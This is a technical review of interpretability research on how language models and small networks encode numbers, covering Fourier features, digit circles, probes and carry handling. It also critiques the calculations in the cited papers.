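In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) used a toy network that adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the result to a decoder, which must return 14 for both 6 + 8 and 5 + 9. This is simplest if both pairs of embeddings add up to the same vector. If that holds for all pairs with equal sums, the embeddings are evenly spaced along a straight line. The network learned this arrangement for ordinary addition, usually once its training set contained at least 40% of all problems. For modular addition, it arranged the embeddings in a circle.

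Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, found the same contrast in a simple feed-forward network and followed it through training. With ordinary addition, the embeddings soon formed an ordered line. Small numbers tend to have small sums, so knowing one of the numbers helps predict the answer. With modular addition, knowing one number leaves every answer equally likely. The embeddings at first all pointed in nearly the same direction, and only later formed a ring.

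Both results support the central claim of *Convergent Evolution*, that wrapping around is what favours a circle. But Yao and colleagues also found that the embeddings for ordinary addition split into odd and even numbers late in training, which Fu and colleagues' account does not predict. A single-token sum can therefore produce a feature with period 2 without any wrapping around, at least in a small network that starts with very small weights.

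Periodic number embeddings can also help a model that would not have developed them by itself. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), a GPT-2-XL model trained only on addition had no Fourier features (periodic components) in its embeddings and was often off by one. GPT-2-small stayed below 60% accuracy when trained from scratch, but consistently reached 100% when given number embeddings from a pretrained model, which did have Fourier features. The absence of these features in a model trained on addition therefore doesn't show that they are useless for the task.

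### Addition in bases 10, 15 and 16

If the periods come from where numbers wrap around, they should change with the base used to write them. Fu and colleagues tested this with six-digit addition in three bases. In base 10, the probes again recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 perfectly. In base 15, they did so for remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the Fourier peaks fell at seemingly arbitrary periods and the probes did no better than chance.

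Fu and colleagues explain this pattern with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem applies when two numbers p and q have no common factor, and it says that the remainders modulo p and modulo q together determine the remainder modulo pq. For example, 7 is odd and leaves 2 on division by 5, and no other digit does both. To add 7 and 8 in this way, one treats the two parts separately:

- Odd plus even is odd.
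- The remainders modulo 5 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5 and so leave 0.

A number's remainders modulo 2 and 5 determine its last digit. For example, 15 is odd and divisible by 5, and the only such digit is 5. Addition modulo 10 therefore splits into two independent additions, modulo 2 and modulo 5, and addition modulo 15 splits into additions modulo 3 and modulo 5. Addition modulo 16 can't be split this way because every factor of 16 except 1 is even. For instance, 3 and 11 are both odd and both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 8, so their remainders modulo 2 and 8 don't distinguish them. Fu and colleagues conclude that training in base 16 does too little to make the model learn remainders modulo 2.

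The theorem does not support that conclusion. In base 16, as in base 10, whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether each operand is odd or even. Knowing whether the sum is odd or even would cut the possible values of a base-16 digit from sixteen to eight, and knowing its remainder modulo 4 would cut them to four. The remainder modulo 4 already determines the remainder modulo 2, but both are still useful. The theorem explains why a model might split a task into independent parts, but not why it would fail to use a helpful part when no such split exists.

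The theorem also fits poorly with the derivation from three-digit groups. Since 1000 = 8 × 125, the theorem splits addition modulo 1000 into addition modulo 8 and addition modulo 125. It can't reduce the 8 to 2 or the 125 to 5, for the same reason that it can't split 16, yet in base 10 the probes for 2 and 5 were nearly perfect. The derivation predicts a two-hour clock in base 16, because 16 and all its powers are even. Base 16 is therefore a counterexample to the idea that wrapping around alone produces a clock for every divisor.

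Other work on modular addition suggests that a network doesn't need to use the divisors of the modulus. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), each neuron of a two-layer network learned a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all the available frequencies about equally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how such a network can find the answer. Each frequency narrows the answer to a rough set of candidates, and the sets from several frequencies overlap at the correct number. Randomly chosen frequencies are sufficient, even if they don't divide the modulus, and the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

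A base-16 model could therefore add well with arbitrary frequencies and no feature for odd and even. On this view, the peaks in base 16 are expected, and the neat periods in bases 10 and 15 need an explanation. Probes of the base-16 model's embeddings also can't rule out that it failed to learn to add properly.

A different task shows that a power-of-two base is not an obstacle in itself. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) trained transformers to find the largest number that divides two others. The model learned to recognize the powers of two from 1 to 64 as divisors when numbers were written in base 2, but only 1 and 31 when they were written in base 31. This supports the broader idea that the base determines which divisors a model learns. It is weaker evidence about embeddings, because in base 2 a model can recognize a multiple of 4 by the two zeros at its end.

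### What single-digit tokens should produce

The same derivation can be applied to single-digit tokens, although this is an inference that Fu and colleagues do not report. Each digit of the answer is then (a + b + γ) mod 10, so training should favour periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the ten digit embeddings. Periods of 4 or 8 would lose the advantage they have with aligned groups of three digits, because they divide 1000 but not 10.

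This prediction is hard to test with the same tools. A probe for remainders modulo 10 would have only one digit to train on for each remainder and none left to test on. A Fourier spectrum of ten points has only five periods, so even random embeddings can seem to match a few of them fairly well.

The best evidence comes from small models that multiply. In long multiplication, too, each answer digit is a column total plus a carry, modulo 10. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a model with 4.8 million parameters and tied embeddings to multiply four-digit numbers. It learned to place the digits 0 to 9 on a circle in order of value, as the derivation would suggest. The best run, which used a space token between digits, got 89% of products right. Nearly all the wrong digits were off by one. A small error in the angle would cause this, but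 so would a carry that is one too high or too low.

Bai and colleagues found a related pattern in the model that learned to multiply using written steps, which they gradually removed during training. In its last layer, the even digits formed one pentagon and the odd digits formed another, parallel to the first. This arrangement combines a period of 2 with a period of 5. A formula with periods of 2, 5 and 10 accounted for 99% of the variation in the last layer and 84% in the embeddings. The 84% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula has six terms for only ten digits and would account for about 56% of the variation in random numbers.

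The other model used the same single-digit tokens but failed to learn multiplication, and its last layer had no visible pattern. Both models had to write digits modulo 10, but the pentagons appeared only in the one that had learned the task, so the requirement alone did not produce them.

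## What probes find in the numbers a pretrained model reads

Most of the numbers in a pretrained model's training data appear in ordinary text, as dates, prices and page numbers, and only a few appear in arithmetic problems. Probes can recover a number's decimal digits and rough size from such models, and they find much the same information whether the tokenizer makes 347 one token or three. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with multi-digit tokens.

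### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They tested Llama 3 8B, which has a token for every number up to 999, and Mistral 7B, which reads single digits. They gave each model the numbers from 1 to 2,000, one at a time with no other text, and recorded the residual stream at each number's last token. They trained probes on 1,800 of the numbers and tested them on the other 200.

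Each probe looks for one digit on a circle. In base b, the digit t belongs at the point

(cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)).

Training finds a two-row matrix P that brings Ph, where h is the model's vector, as close as possible to this point. The digit read from a new vector is the angle of Ph times b/2π, rounded to the nearest whole number. For example, the tens digit of 375 is 7, so in base 10 its angle should be seven tenths of a full turn, or 252°. If the probe finds an angle of 259°, the formula gives 7.2, which rounds to 7. A number counts as correct only if the probes get all its digits right.

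In base 10, the probes read 91% of the numbers correctly in Llama 3 and 92% in Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In Mistral's best layer, they made no mistakes. In most other bases, they got at most 20% right. They did better in base 5, but still much worse than in base 10. A probe that placed every number on one circle with 2,000 positions got fewer than 1% right.

Levy and Geva take this last failure as a sign that the models don't represent the whole value directly, but such a probe has almost no room for error. Neighbouring numbers on its circle are 0.18° apart, so an error of a tenth of a degree gives the wrong number, whereas a base-10 probe can be off by up to 18°. The other small bases make a fairer comparison with base 10. In base 13, for instance, numbers up to 2000 have at most three digits instead of four, and each probe can be off by almost 14°. Accuracy was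 still far lower than in base 10, so both models evidently favour decimal digits.

Even Mistral, whose tokens are decimal digits, has to combine information from several tokens to do this. At the last token of 375, its input is only a 5, and attention has to bring in the 3 and the 7 from earlier positions. The same is true of Llama 3 with four-digit numbers. It splits 1375 into 137|5, so for about half of the test numbers the last token holds only the units digit. Shorter numbers are single tokens in Llama 3, and nothing about the token for 375 shows that its middle digit is 7, so the model has to learn this from text.

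The digit code also extends to number words. Levy and Geva applied the Llama 3 probes, without retraining, to the words from "zero" to "fifty", and in the best layer the probes decoded 68.6% of the words correctly.

Llama 3's errors also suggest that it represents numbers by their digits. When it added seven numbers, it was usually off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When it compared two numbers that differed in a single digit, it did no better if that digit was in the hundreds place (92% correct) than if it was in the units place (94%). A model that worked only with sizes should find the larger difference easier and should miss sums by small amounts. Llama 3 wrote each sum as a single token, so the wrong digits didn't come from writing the answer one digit at a time.

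To test whether Llama 3 uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as 375 + 0 and changed the number's vector at layer 3. They reversed the two components that the probe reads for one digit, which moves the digit half a turn around the circle. For the tens digit of 375, this turns 7 into 2, so the model should answer 325. The model gave the intended answer 10% of the time for the tens digit and 15% for the hundreds and units digits, and came close about half the time overall. Replacing the number with a random one would give the intended answer 0.1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the model can't rely on them alone. Levy and Geva also had to enlarge the reversed components 19-fold, the largest increase possible before the model stopped answering with numbers.

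### Rough size

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models, all of which read single digits. Their probe, trained on additions with operands of two to ten digits, predicts log₂ of a number as a weighted sum of the entries in the model's vector. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values, but in every layer fewer than half were within 1%.

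A strong correlation is easy to get over such a wide range. The logarithms run from about 3 to 33, with a standard deviation of about 8.6. A probe that explained 99% of their variance would still typically be off by 0.86, or a factor of 1.8 in the number itself. Its output would indicate roughly how long the number is and little more. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the probe predicted nearly the same value for all numbers of equal length. Its predictions were much better around layer 10.

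Zhu and colleagues could also read a running value at each digit of a long number. At the 3 in 12345678, the probe finds 123. But Mistral doesn't seem to use this value when it adds. In an interchange intervention, they replaced the vector at the 7 in 5678 + 1234 with the vector from the same place in 9999 + 1234. The answer changed from 6912 to 6932, as if the first operand were 5698. The new vector held a running value of 999, but only the last 9 affected the sum. This complements the test on Llama 3, because it suggests that a model with single-digit tokens also adds with digits.

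Both teams studied Mistral 7B, so the same model must contain both codes. The logarithmic code gives an approximate size, and the circles give exact digits. Zhu and colleagues found that size has some influence on the answer. Pushing Mistral's vectors at the end of the prompt toward a larger answer made the model give a larger number 73% of the time. But they counted any larger number as a success, so this doesn't show that the model uses size to get exact answers.

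Newer models encode size in a similar way. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained logarithmic probes on seven open models. The median error in Mistral 7B was 2.3% on simple prompts and about 19% on scientific papers. Across the models, the predicted sizes were useless for comparing two numbers that differed by less than about 15%.

Yuchi and colleagues also trained a probe to identify the larger of two numbers when one is in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² and 580. It was right 96.4% to 98.9% of the time for the four models with single-digit tokens and 93.5% to 95.6% for the three with multi-digit tokens. They don't comment on this difference, which could easily be a coincidence, because several of the seven models are closely related and the models differ in much more than their tokenizers.

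The number of digits in a number affects how models of both kinds represent it. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) measured distances between the vectors for different numbers in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3. If only size mattered, the distance between two numbers should follow the difference of their logarithms. In every model, adding a fixed jump between 9 and 10 to this logarithmic formula improved the fit, as did adding one between 99 and 100. Llama 3 has the same jumps, although it reads 9, 10, 99 and 100 as one token each.

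Cacioli suggests that an extra token makes the jump larger. That matches the results at 10, but not those at 100, where including the jump improved the fit more for Llama 3 than for Gemma, Qwen or Mistral. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), which describes numbers in GPT-J as points on a helix, also found a sharp break at 100 among numbers that are all single tokens. Models seem to learn how many digits a number has even when the number of tokens stays the same.

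### The Fourier spectrum of an embedding table

If each number has its own token, researchers can compute the Fourier spectrum of the embeddings without running the model. Let e(n) be the embedding of the number n, for n from 0 to N − 1. Its Fourier transform at the frequency ν is

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), with ν = 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, (N − 1)/N.

The formula multiplies the embeddings by a wave and adds up the products. When the embeddings rise and fall in step with the wave, the products add up to a large sum, and otherwise they mostly cancel. A pattern with period T has frequency 1/T. For example, if one entry of the embedding is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, its period is 2 and its frequency is 1/2. At ν = 1/2 the wave also alternates between 1 and −1, so every product is 1. If N is 1000, the products add up to 1000. Dividing by √1000 gives about 31.6, and the square of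 that, the power, is 1000. The power of this pattern is zero at every other frequency.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* applied Fourier analysis to the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL, whose irregular tokenizer has a token for every number up to 520. The embeddings had peaks at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with period 2.5 repeats every five whole numbers, so it carries information about remainders modulo 5. Other pretrained models had similar peaks.

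The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add two numbers of up to 260, which it did with 99.7% accuracy. The same network trained on these sums from random weights, without the periodic embeddings, reached 94.4%. To see how the fine-tuned model used periodic features, they converted the output of each attention and feed-forward block into scores for the possible answers and looked for waves in those scores. For 15 + 93 = 108, waves with long periods favoured answers near 108, and waves with short periods favoured answers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by a small number such as 2. One feed-forward block, for example, raised the scores of all even numbers.

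They tested the importance of these waves by filtering them out of the blocks' outputs. The cut-off was a period of about 10.4, so the slow waves were those with longer periods. Accuracy fell as follows:

| Blocks filtered | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| feed-forward | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the feed-forward blocks, the model was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in the attention blocks, it was off by less than 6. The feed-forward blocks therefore supply most of the information about size, and attention supplies most of the information about remainders. The division isn't strict, because each kind of block can partly make up for the other. Removing fast waves from the feed-forward blocks alone lowers accuracy by only 1.6 points, but removing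 them from both kinds of block lowers it far more than removing them from attention alone.

GPT-2-XL thus combines a rough size with exact remainders, much like the two codes in Mistral. However, these filters act on the answer. Every operand and answer was also a single token, so the filters don't show how a model with single-digit tokens would produce the same sum.

### Peaks without readable remainders

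*Convergent Evolution* found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined. The systems included transformers from GPT-2 to Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, non-transformer language models such as Mamba, and two older methods of turning words into vectors, GloVe and FastText. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text had these peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often. Such a count can distinguish 340 from its neighbours, but it doesn't show that 341 and 347 have different last digits.

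A peak therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the remainder, a property called mod-T separability. Fu and colleagues relate this property to Φ, the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T. When the numbers are sorted into T groups by remainder, Φ is proportional to how far apart the groups' average embeddings lie. Fu and colleagues prove that a probe can't do better than chance if Φ is zero, and that it may do barely better than chance no matter how large Φ is.

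A small case shows how the second part works. Take the numbers from 0 to 24, let T be 5, and place each number on a line at

e(n) = A · (n mod 5) + B · ⌊n/5⌋,

where ⌊n/5⌋ is n divided by 5 and rounded down. Let A be 1. If B is 0.01, the numbers that leave a remainder of 2 (2, 7, 12, 17 and 22) sit at 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 and 2.04. Every remainder has its own cluster, and four cuts separate them all. If B is 10, the same numbers sit at 2, 12, 22, 32 and 42, with numbers of every other remainder in between. A linear probe can divide the line into at most five stretches, one for each remainder, so it gets at most 9 of the 25 numbers right, or 36%. Guessing would get 20%. Yet Φ is 50 in both cases, because B moves the averages of all five groups by the same amount. With 1,000 numbers and T = 10, the best possible score falls to 10.9%.

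The first part of the theorem is true of the probes that Fu and colleagues trained, but not of every linear classifier. If the numbers from 0 to 5 sit at −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2, the even numbers (−1, −1 and 2) and the odd ones (1, 1 and −2) both average zero, so Φ is zero for T = 2. But the rule "negative means even" classifies four of the six correctly. Logistic regression, which they used for their linear probes, would not learn this rule, because when the averages are equal it minimizes its loss by giving both classes the same probability.

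The gap also occurs in practice. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of up to about 300 million parameters on the same ten billion tokens of web text. The embeddings of an LSTM, an older type of network, had more Fourier power at period 10 than a transformer's, but probes for remainders stayed near chance on them. On the transformer's embeddings, the probes reached a Cohen's κ of 96% for remainders modulo 2 and 85% modulo 10. In the LSTM, the differences between numbers with the same remainder obscured the periodic signal, as a large B does in the example. A Fourier spectrum alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned remainders.

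### What ordinary text teaches

Training on single-token addition alone did not reliably produce readable remainders, yet this transformer learned them from web text in which every number up to 999 was a single token. To find out what in the text was responsible, Fu and colleagues altered it in several ways and trained a new transformer each time:

| Training text | κ for remainders modulo 10 |
|---|---|
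| unaltered | 85.4% |
| at most eight number tokens visible together | 77.2% |
| context cut to 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| one number token visible at a time | 45.0% |
| context cut to two tokens | 40.6% |
| numbers replaced by runs of numbers from other documents | 28.8% |
| each number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | about 0% |

All the versions had nearly identical Fourier peaks, so how often each number occurs is enough to produce the peaks. To make remainders readable, the model also had to learn from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby, and neither source alone produced the full effect. Changing the optimizer from Muon to AdamW also lowered κ from 85% to 72%.

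Models can therefore learn remainders from text as well as from sums that wrap around at the end of a token. Learning from text is gradual, without the sudden jump seen in some models trained on addition. Every run in this experiment used Llama 3's tokenizer, so the results don't show whether a model with a different tokenizer would learn as much about remainders from the same text.

### Remainders in finished models

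Fu and colleagues also probed the embeddings of eight finished models. These are the κ values for five of them, in percent:

| Model | Numbers below 1000 with their own token | mod 2 | mod 3 | mod 5 | mod 7 | mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 819 | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1000 | 100.0 | 34.3 | 99.7 | −7.1 | 99.8 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 877 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 5.7 | 99.9 |
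| Llama 3 8B | 1000 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1000 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 99.9 |

Probes can recover a number's remainder modulo 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly from all of the models. They work as well on GPT-2 as on Llama 3, even though GPT-2's irregular tokenizer lacks tokens for 181 of the numbers, so a regular vocabulary is evidently not necessary for this.

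Remainders modulo 3 are more revealing, because they depend on every digit. The digits of 347 add up to 14, which leaves 2 when divided by 3, and so does 347. Probes can read this remainder almost perfectly from the embeddings of three models in the table, so those embeddings contain more than a list of separate digits. This is compatible with the low accuracy in base 3 that Levy and Geva found, also on Llama 3 8B, because their probes had to get up to seven base-3 digits right for each number, and the remainder modulo 3 is only the last of those digits. A low score in some base therefore doesn't rule out that the model represents part of the number in that base.

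A suitable probe can even recover a number's exact value from its embedding. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, described each number from 0 to 999 by a set of sine and cosine waves. Their probe learns to match embeddings to these descriptions and picks the number that fits best. Since every number has a description, the probe can identify numbers it never saw in training. It was nearly perfect on most of the Llama 3, Phi-4 and OLMo 2 models they tested, and scored zero when they shuffled the embeddings.

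Earlier probes for the whole value therefore failed because they assumed the wrong shape, not because the information was missing. A straight line or a single large circle must distinguish a thousand or more positions along one scale. Several waves of different lengths can identify the position in combination, as the hands of a clock identify the time. This also fits with Levy and Geva's results, since a number's digits together determine its value.

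The quality of these embeddings affects arithmetic somewhat. In a Llama 3 model with one billion parameters, the probe misread only four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted those four embeddings until the probe read them correctly, and the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. But the wave pattern isn't necessary for accurate addition. In OLMo 2 32B, the pattern was weak and the probe did poorly, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong.

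Many of the same researchers later argued that models of different families learn almost the same number embeddings. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), they found that eight models from the Llama 3, Phi-4 and OLMo 2 families all had the same 63 strongest frequencies. They chose 63 because it was the largest number for which the agreement was perfect, but the embeddings were also unusually similar by a measure that doesn't involve frequencies. The word "universal" goes too far, however, because all eight models have a token for each number from 0 to 999, and the comparison doesn't cover any other kind of tokenizer.

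### Numbers that fill several tokens

These embedding tests don't work on a single-digit model, which has only ten number embeddings. To study longer numbers, researchers have to run the model and probe the residual stream, usually at the number's last token. Unlike an embedding, the residual stream there depends on what attention has copied from the earlier tokens.

Models with multi-digit tokens need the same treatment for numbers above 999. Fu and colleagues probed the middle layers of seven such models for the remainders of numbers up to 999,999. The probes were again nearly perfect for remainders modulo 2, 5, 10 and 100, and near chance modulo 7. For remainders modulo 1000, κ was 98.1% for GPT-2, 98.7% for Mamba, and between 88.4% and 92.1% for three Llama 3 models.

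Fu and colleagues call this a harder test because the last token alone doesn't determine the number, but that token often determines the remainder. Llama 3 splits 123456 into 123|456, and 456 is the remainder modulo 1000. Only shorter numbers, such as 12345 (123|45), require a digit from the first token. If the numbers were spread evenly, 90% of them had six digits, and a probe using only the last token could score about 91%. The Llama 3 results are close to that, so they are little evidence that information moved between tokens. Those for GPT-2 and Mamba are more informative, because an irregular tokenizer often leaves fewer than three digits in the last token.

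Štefánik and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B more directly. They took long numbers in news articles and used a probe to try to recover each earlier token from the vector at the last one. The probe was right 99% of the time for the token immediately before the last. Accuracy dropped quickly in numbers of more than three tokens, and was near zero for the token five places back. Llama 3 therefore collects the parts of a number at its last token, but less completely when the number is long.

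They also found that probes trained on numbers in ordinary sentences worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary sentences. Levy and Geva used bare numbers and Zhu and colleagues used addition questions, so the probe accuracies they report may not hold for numbers in ordinary sentences.

The best evidence that the last token represents the whole number in single-digit models is still Levy and Geva's perfect probe score in one layer of Mistral, for numbers of up to four tokens. The exact value is harder to recover from longer numbers. Zhu and colleagues found that the running value in eight-digit numbers grew less precise with each digit, most of all in Llama 2. Llama 2's addition accuracy also fell sharply at six digits, and they suspect the two are connected. If the loss of precision depends on the number of tokens, it will affect a single-digit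 model at about a third of the length at which it affects a model with three-digit tokens, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of model on the same long numbers.

There is less evidence on Gemma and Qwen. The results on size and length above cover both families, but they don't show whether each digit has its own circle. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found a circle of digits in Gemma 2 2B, which also splits numbers into single digits. The circle appeared in layer 25 but not in layer 15, and it represented the hundreds digit of a sum the model was about to write, so it is evidence about the answer rather than the numbers the model had read.

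Models with whole-number tokens and models with digit tokens may need very different amounts of training, even if they end up with similar digit codes. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) compared OLMo 2's whole-number tokens with digit tokens on problems with two-digit operands. The model with digit tokens reached 90% accuracy 6.6 times sooner. A model with whole-number tokens could learn about as fast if training also steered its number representations towards a shape that encodes place value, such as a helix. The same steering added little with digit tokens, which already split 47 into 4 and 7.

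## How much of the sum is computed before the first answer token

To complete 147 + 255 =, a model has to write 402. Llama 3 writes it as one token, so it needs all three digits at once. Mistral 7B starts with only the 4, but whether that digit should be 3 or 4 depends on the other two columns. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel et al., 2025) argues that pretrained models account for only one digit beyond the token they are writing, however they split numbers. The paper's results show that distant carries are hard for both kinds of model, but also that the one-digit limit is too strict.

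### Probing for the digits of the answer

Baeumel and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and two models that split numbers into single-digit tokens, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They generated 5,000 additions of two three-digit numbers, all with three-digit answers, and recorded the vector at the last token of each prompt, from which the model predicts its first answer token. For every layer, they used 4,500 problems to train separate linear probes for the hundreds, tens and units digits of the answer, and tested the probes on the other 500.

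In Llama 3, the probes read all three digits accurately. In Gemma and Mistral, they read the hundreds digit accurately and the tens digit less well, and their accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24% in every layer, compared with 10% for guessing. This largely fits the minimal computation hypothesis that Baeumel and colleagues later proposed, since each model mainly represents what its next token requires.

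The hundreds digit of a sum depends on the units column only through its carry. As in the small models trained on addition, a probe that could detect only a column's carry would predict that column's digit correctly about 19% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues infer that Gemma and Mistral disregard the units column when they write the hundreds digit, but a probe score below 24% for the units digit doesn't show this.

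Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on Llama 3 8B Instruct that detected carries in the units, tens and hundreds columns almost perfectly by layer 19 of 32. The individual digits of the answer became easy to read only after about layer 28. When each layer's vector was converted directly into a prediction, the correct answer began to rank first between layers 23 and 31, depending on the problem. A model with three-digit tokens thus seems to compute all the carries inside a token during a single forward pass.

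This evidence also has a weakness, because a linear probe could compute the carry even if the model hadn't. Two digits produce a carry when their sum reaches a threshold, and a linear probe can add two quantities and compare the total with a threshold. The probe would only need the vector to contain the sizes of the operands' digits.

### The one-digit lookahead rule

The probe results led Baeumel and colleagues to propose a rule for how models anticipate carries. Suppose a model is about to write the hundreds digit, and let t be the sum of the two tens digits. The units column may add a carry of 1 to t, but the rule doesn't check whether it does. Instead, it works out the carry into the hundreds both ways, as

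⌊t/10⌋ and ⌊(t + 1)/10⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the two results differ, it picks one at random.

In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, or 14 with a carry from the ones digits. Either total carries a 1 into the hundreds, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which matches the full sum, 440.

In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so they carry into the hundreds only if the units digits also carry. The rule doesn't use the units digits, so it picks between 3 and 4 at random for the first digit and is right only half the time. Here 7 + 5 does carry, and the answer is 402. With two operands, a digit sum of 9 is the only case the rule can't settle.

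### Checking the predicted accuracy

The sum of two digits can take 19 values, from 0 to 18. The rule is always right for 18 of them and right half the time for the other, so Baeumel and colleagues predict an accuracy of (18 + 0.5)/19, or 97.4%, on the first digit of the answer.

This calculation wrongly treats all 19 sums as equally likely. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, only one adds up to 0, while ten add up to 9 (0 + 9, 1 + 8 and so on up to 9 + 0). With random digits, the rule therefore leaves one problem in ten to a guess, and its expected accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%. Restricting answers to three digits barely changes this figure.

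The version for the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2025 has new models but the same calculation. These are the measured accuracies on the first digit, with and without a solved example in the prompt:

| Model | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, first version | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, revised version | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 7B, first version | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, revised version | 92.2% | 94.6% |
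| Gemma 2 9B, revised version | 98.8% | 99.2% |

The first version describes the match with 97.4% as almost exact. The corrected figure for the rule is 95%, which Mistral about equals and Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B clearly exceed. The Gemma results conflict with the published abstract, in which Baeumel and colleagues call the rule an upper bound on performance.

A model can score slightly above 95% without using the units digits. Random units digits produce a carry only 45% of the time, so assuming no carry is better than guessing at random. If the problems are an even sample of all sums with three-digit answers, always assuming no carry scores about 96%. Both Gemma models score above that too.

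The same correction applies to sums of more than two numbers, on which accuracy falls quickly. With four operands, the units column can carry up to 3, so the rule has to guess whenever the sum of the tens digits ends in 7, 8 or 9. This happens in three problems out of ten, which gives an expected accuracy of 85%, compared with the published prediction of 87.8%. With k operands (up to ten), the corrected prediction is 1 − (k − 1)/20. This is at most three points below the published prediction, so the predicted decline looks much the same. Gemma and Mistral followed that decline fairly closely, but fell below it with eight or more operands.

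### When the tens digits add up to 9

An overall score can match the rule by coincidence, so Baeumel and colleagues also sorted problems by how they carry. Each group contained 100 problems, and the prompts had no solved example. The table combines the two versions and gives accuracy on the hundreds digit:

| Kind of sum | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
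| no carry (231 + 124) | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| carry from units to tens only (236 + 125) | 100% | 99% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| carry from the tens (252 + 163) | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| tens add up to 9, units carry (246 + 155) | 77% | 81% | 68% | 94% | 100% |
| tens add up to 9, no carry (256 + 142) | 71% | 86% | 75% | 80% | 100% |

In these experiments, the two kinds of tokenizer differ most clearly in the last two rows, where the rule gives only a guess. The models with single-digit tokens make most of their errors in those rows. Llama 3 makes none there, because the whole chain of carries falls within one token.

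However, a model that ignored the units column would make more errors than these four do. It couldn't distinguish the problems in the last two rows, so if it assumed a carry in some share of them, it would get that share right in the first of those rows and the same share wrong in the second. Its two scores would therefore add up to about 100%, whatever the share. The actual scores add up to 148% for Mistral, 167% for Gemma 7B, 143% for Gemma 2 2B and 174% for Gemma 2 9B, so all four models must be using the units digits to some extent.

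Baeumel and colleagues attribute Gemma 2 9B's 94% to a tendency to carry when the carry is uncertain. Such a bias can explain why one score is higher than the other, but not why both are well above 50%.

### Carrying from one three-digit token to the next

Llama 3 writes a three-digit answer as a single token, so sums that short can't show whether it anticipates later tokens. Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave it pairs of six-digit numbers, which it reads and writes as two three-digit tokens each. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the model has to write 223 before 016, but the first token is 223 rather than 222 only because 382 + 634 exceeds 999.

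They used three groups of 100 problems:

- sums without any carries, such as 111,234 + 111,514
- sums with a direct carry from the hundreds to the thousands, such as 111,721 + 111,435
- sums with a cascade, such as 111,382 + 111,634, where the hundreds digits add up to 9 and only a carry from the tens pushes them over.

If Llama 3 uses only one digit beyond its current token, only the cascades should be hard. Its accuracy on the thousands digit did fall sharply for them, which suggests that its lookahead is closer to one digit than to one token. This is surprising because 382 and 634 are single tokens for Llama 3, and it adds three-digit numbers almost perfectly when they are the whole problem. It evidently does this calculation less reliably when it needs only the carry.

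The revised version adds Llama 3 70B, whose accuracy on the thousands digit was 79% without carries, 67% with a direct carry and 48% with a cascade. Baeumel and colleagues say this matches the smaller model's behaviour exactly, but the rule explains neither the drop from 79% to 67% nor the 21% error rate without carries. Yan measured an overall accuracy of 95.3% on six-digit additions for the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct, so the 70B scores may reflect trouble with the prompt as well as with carries.

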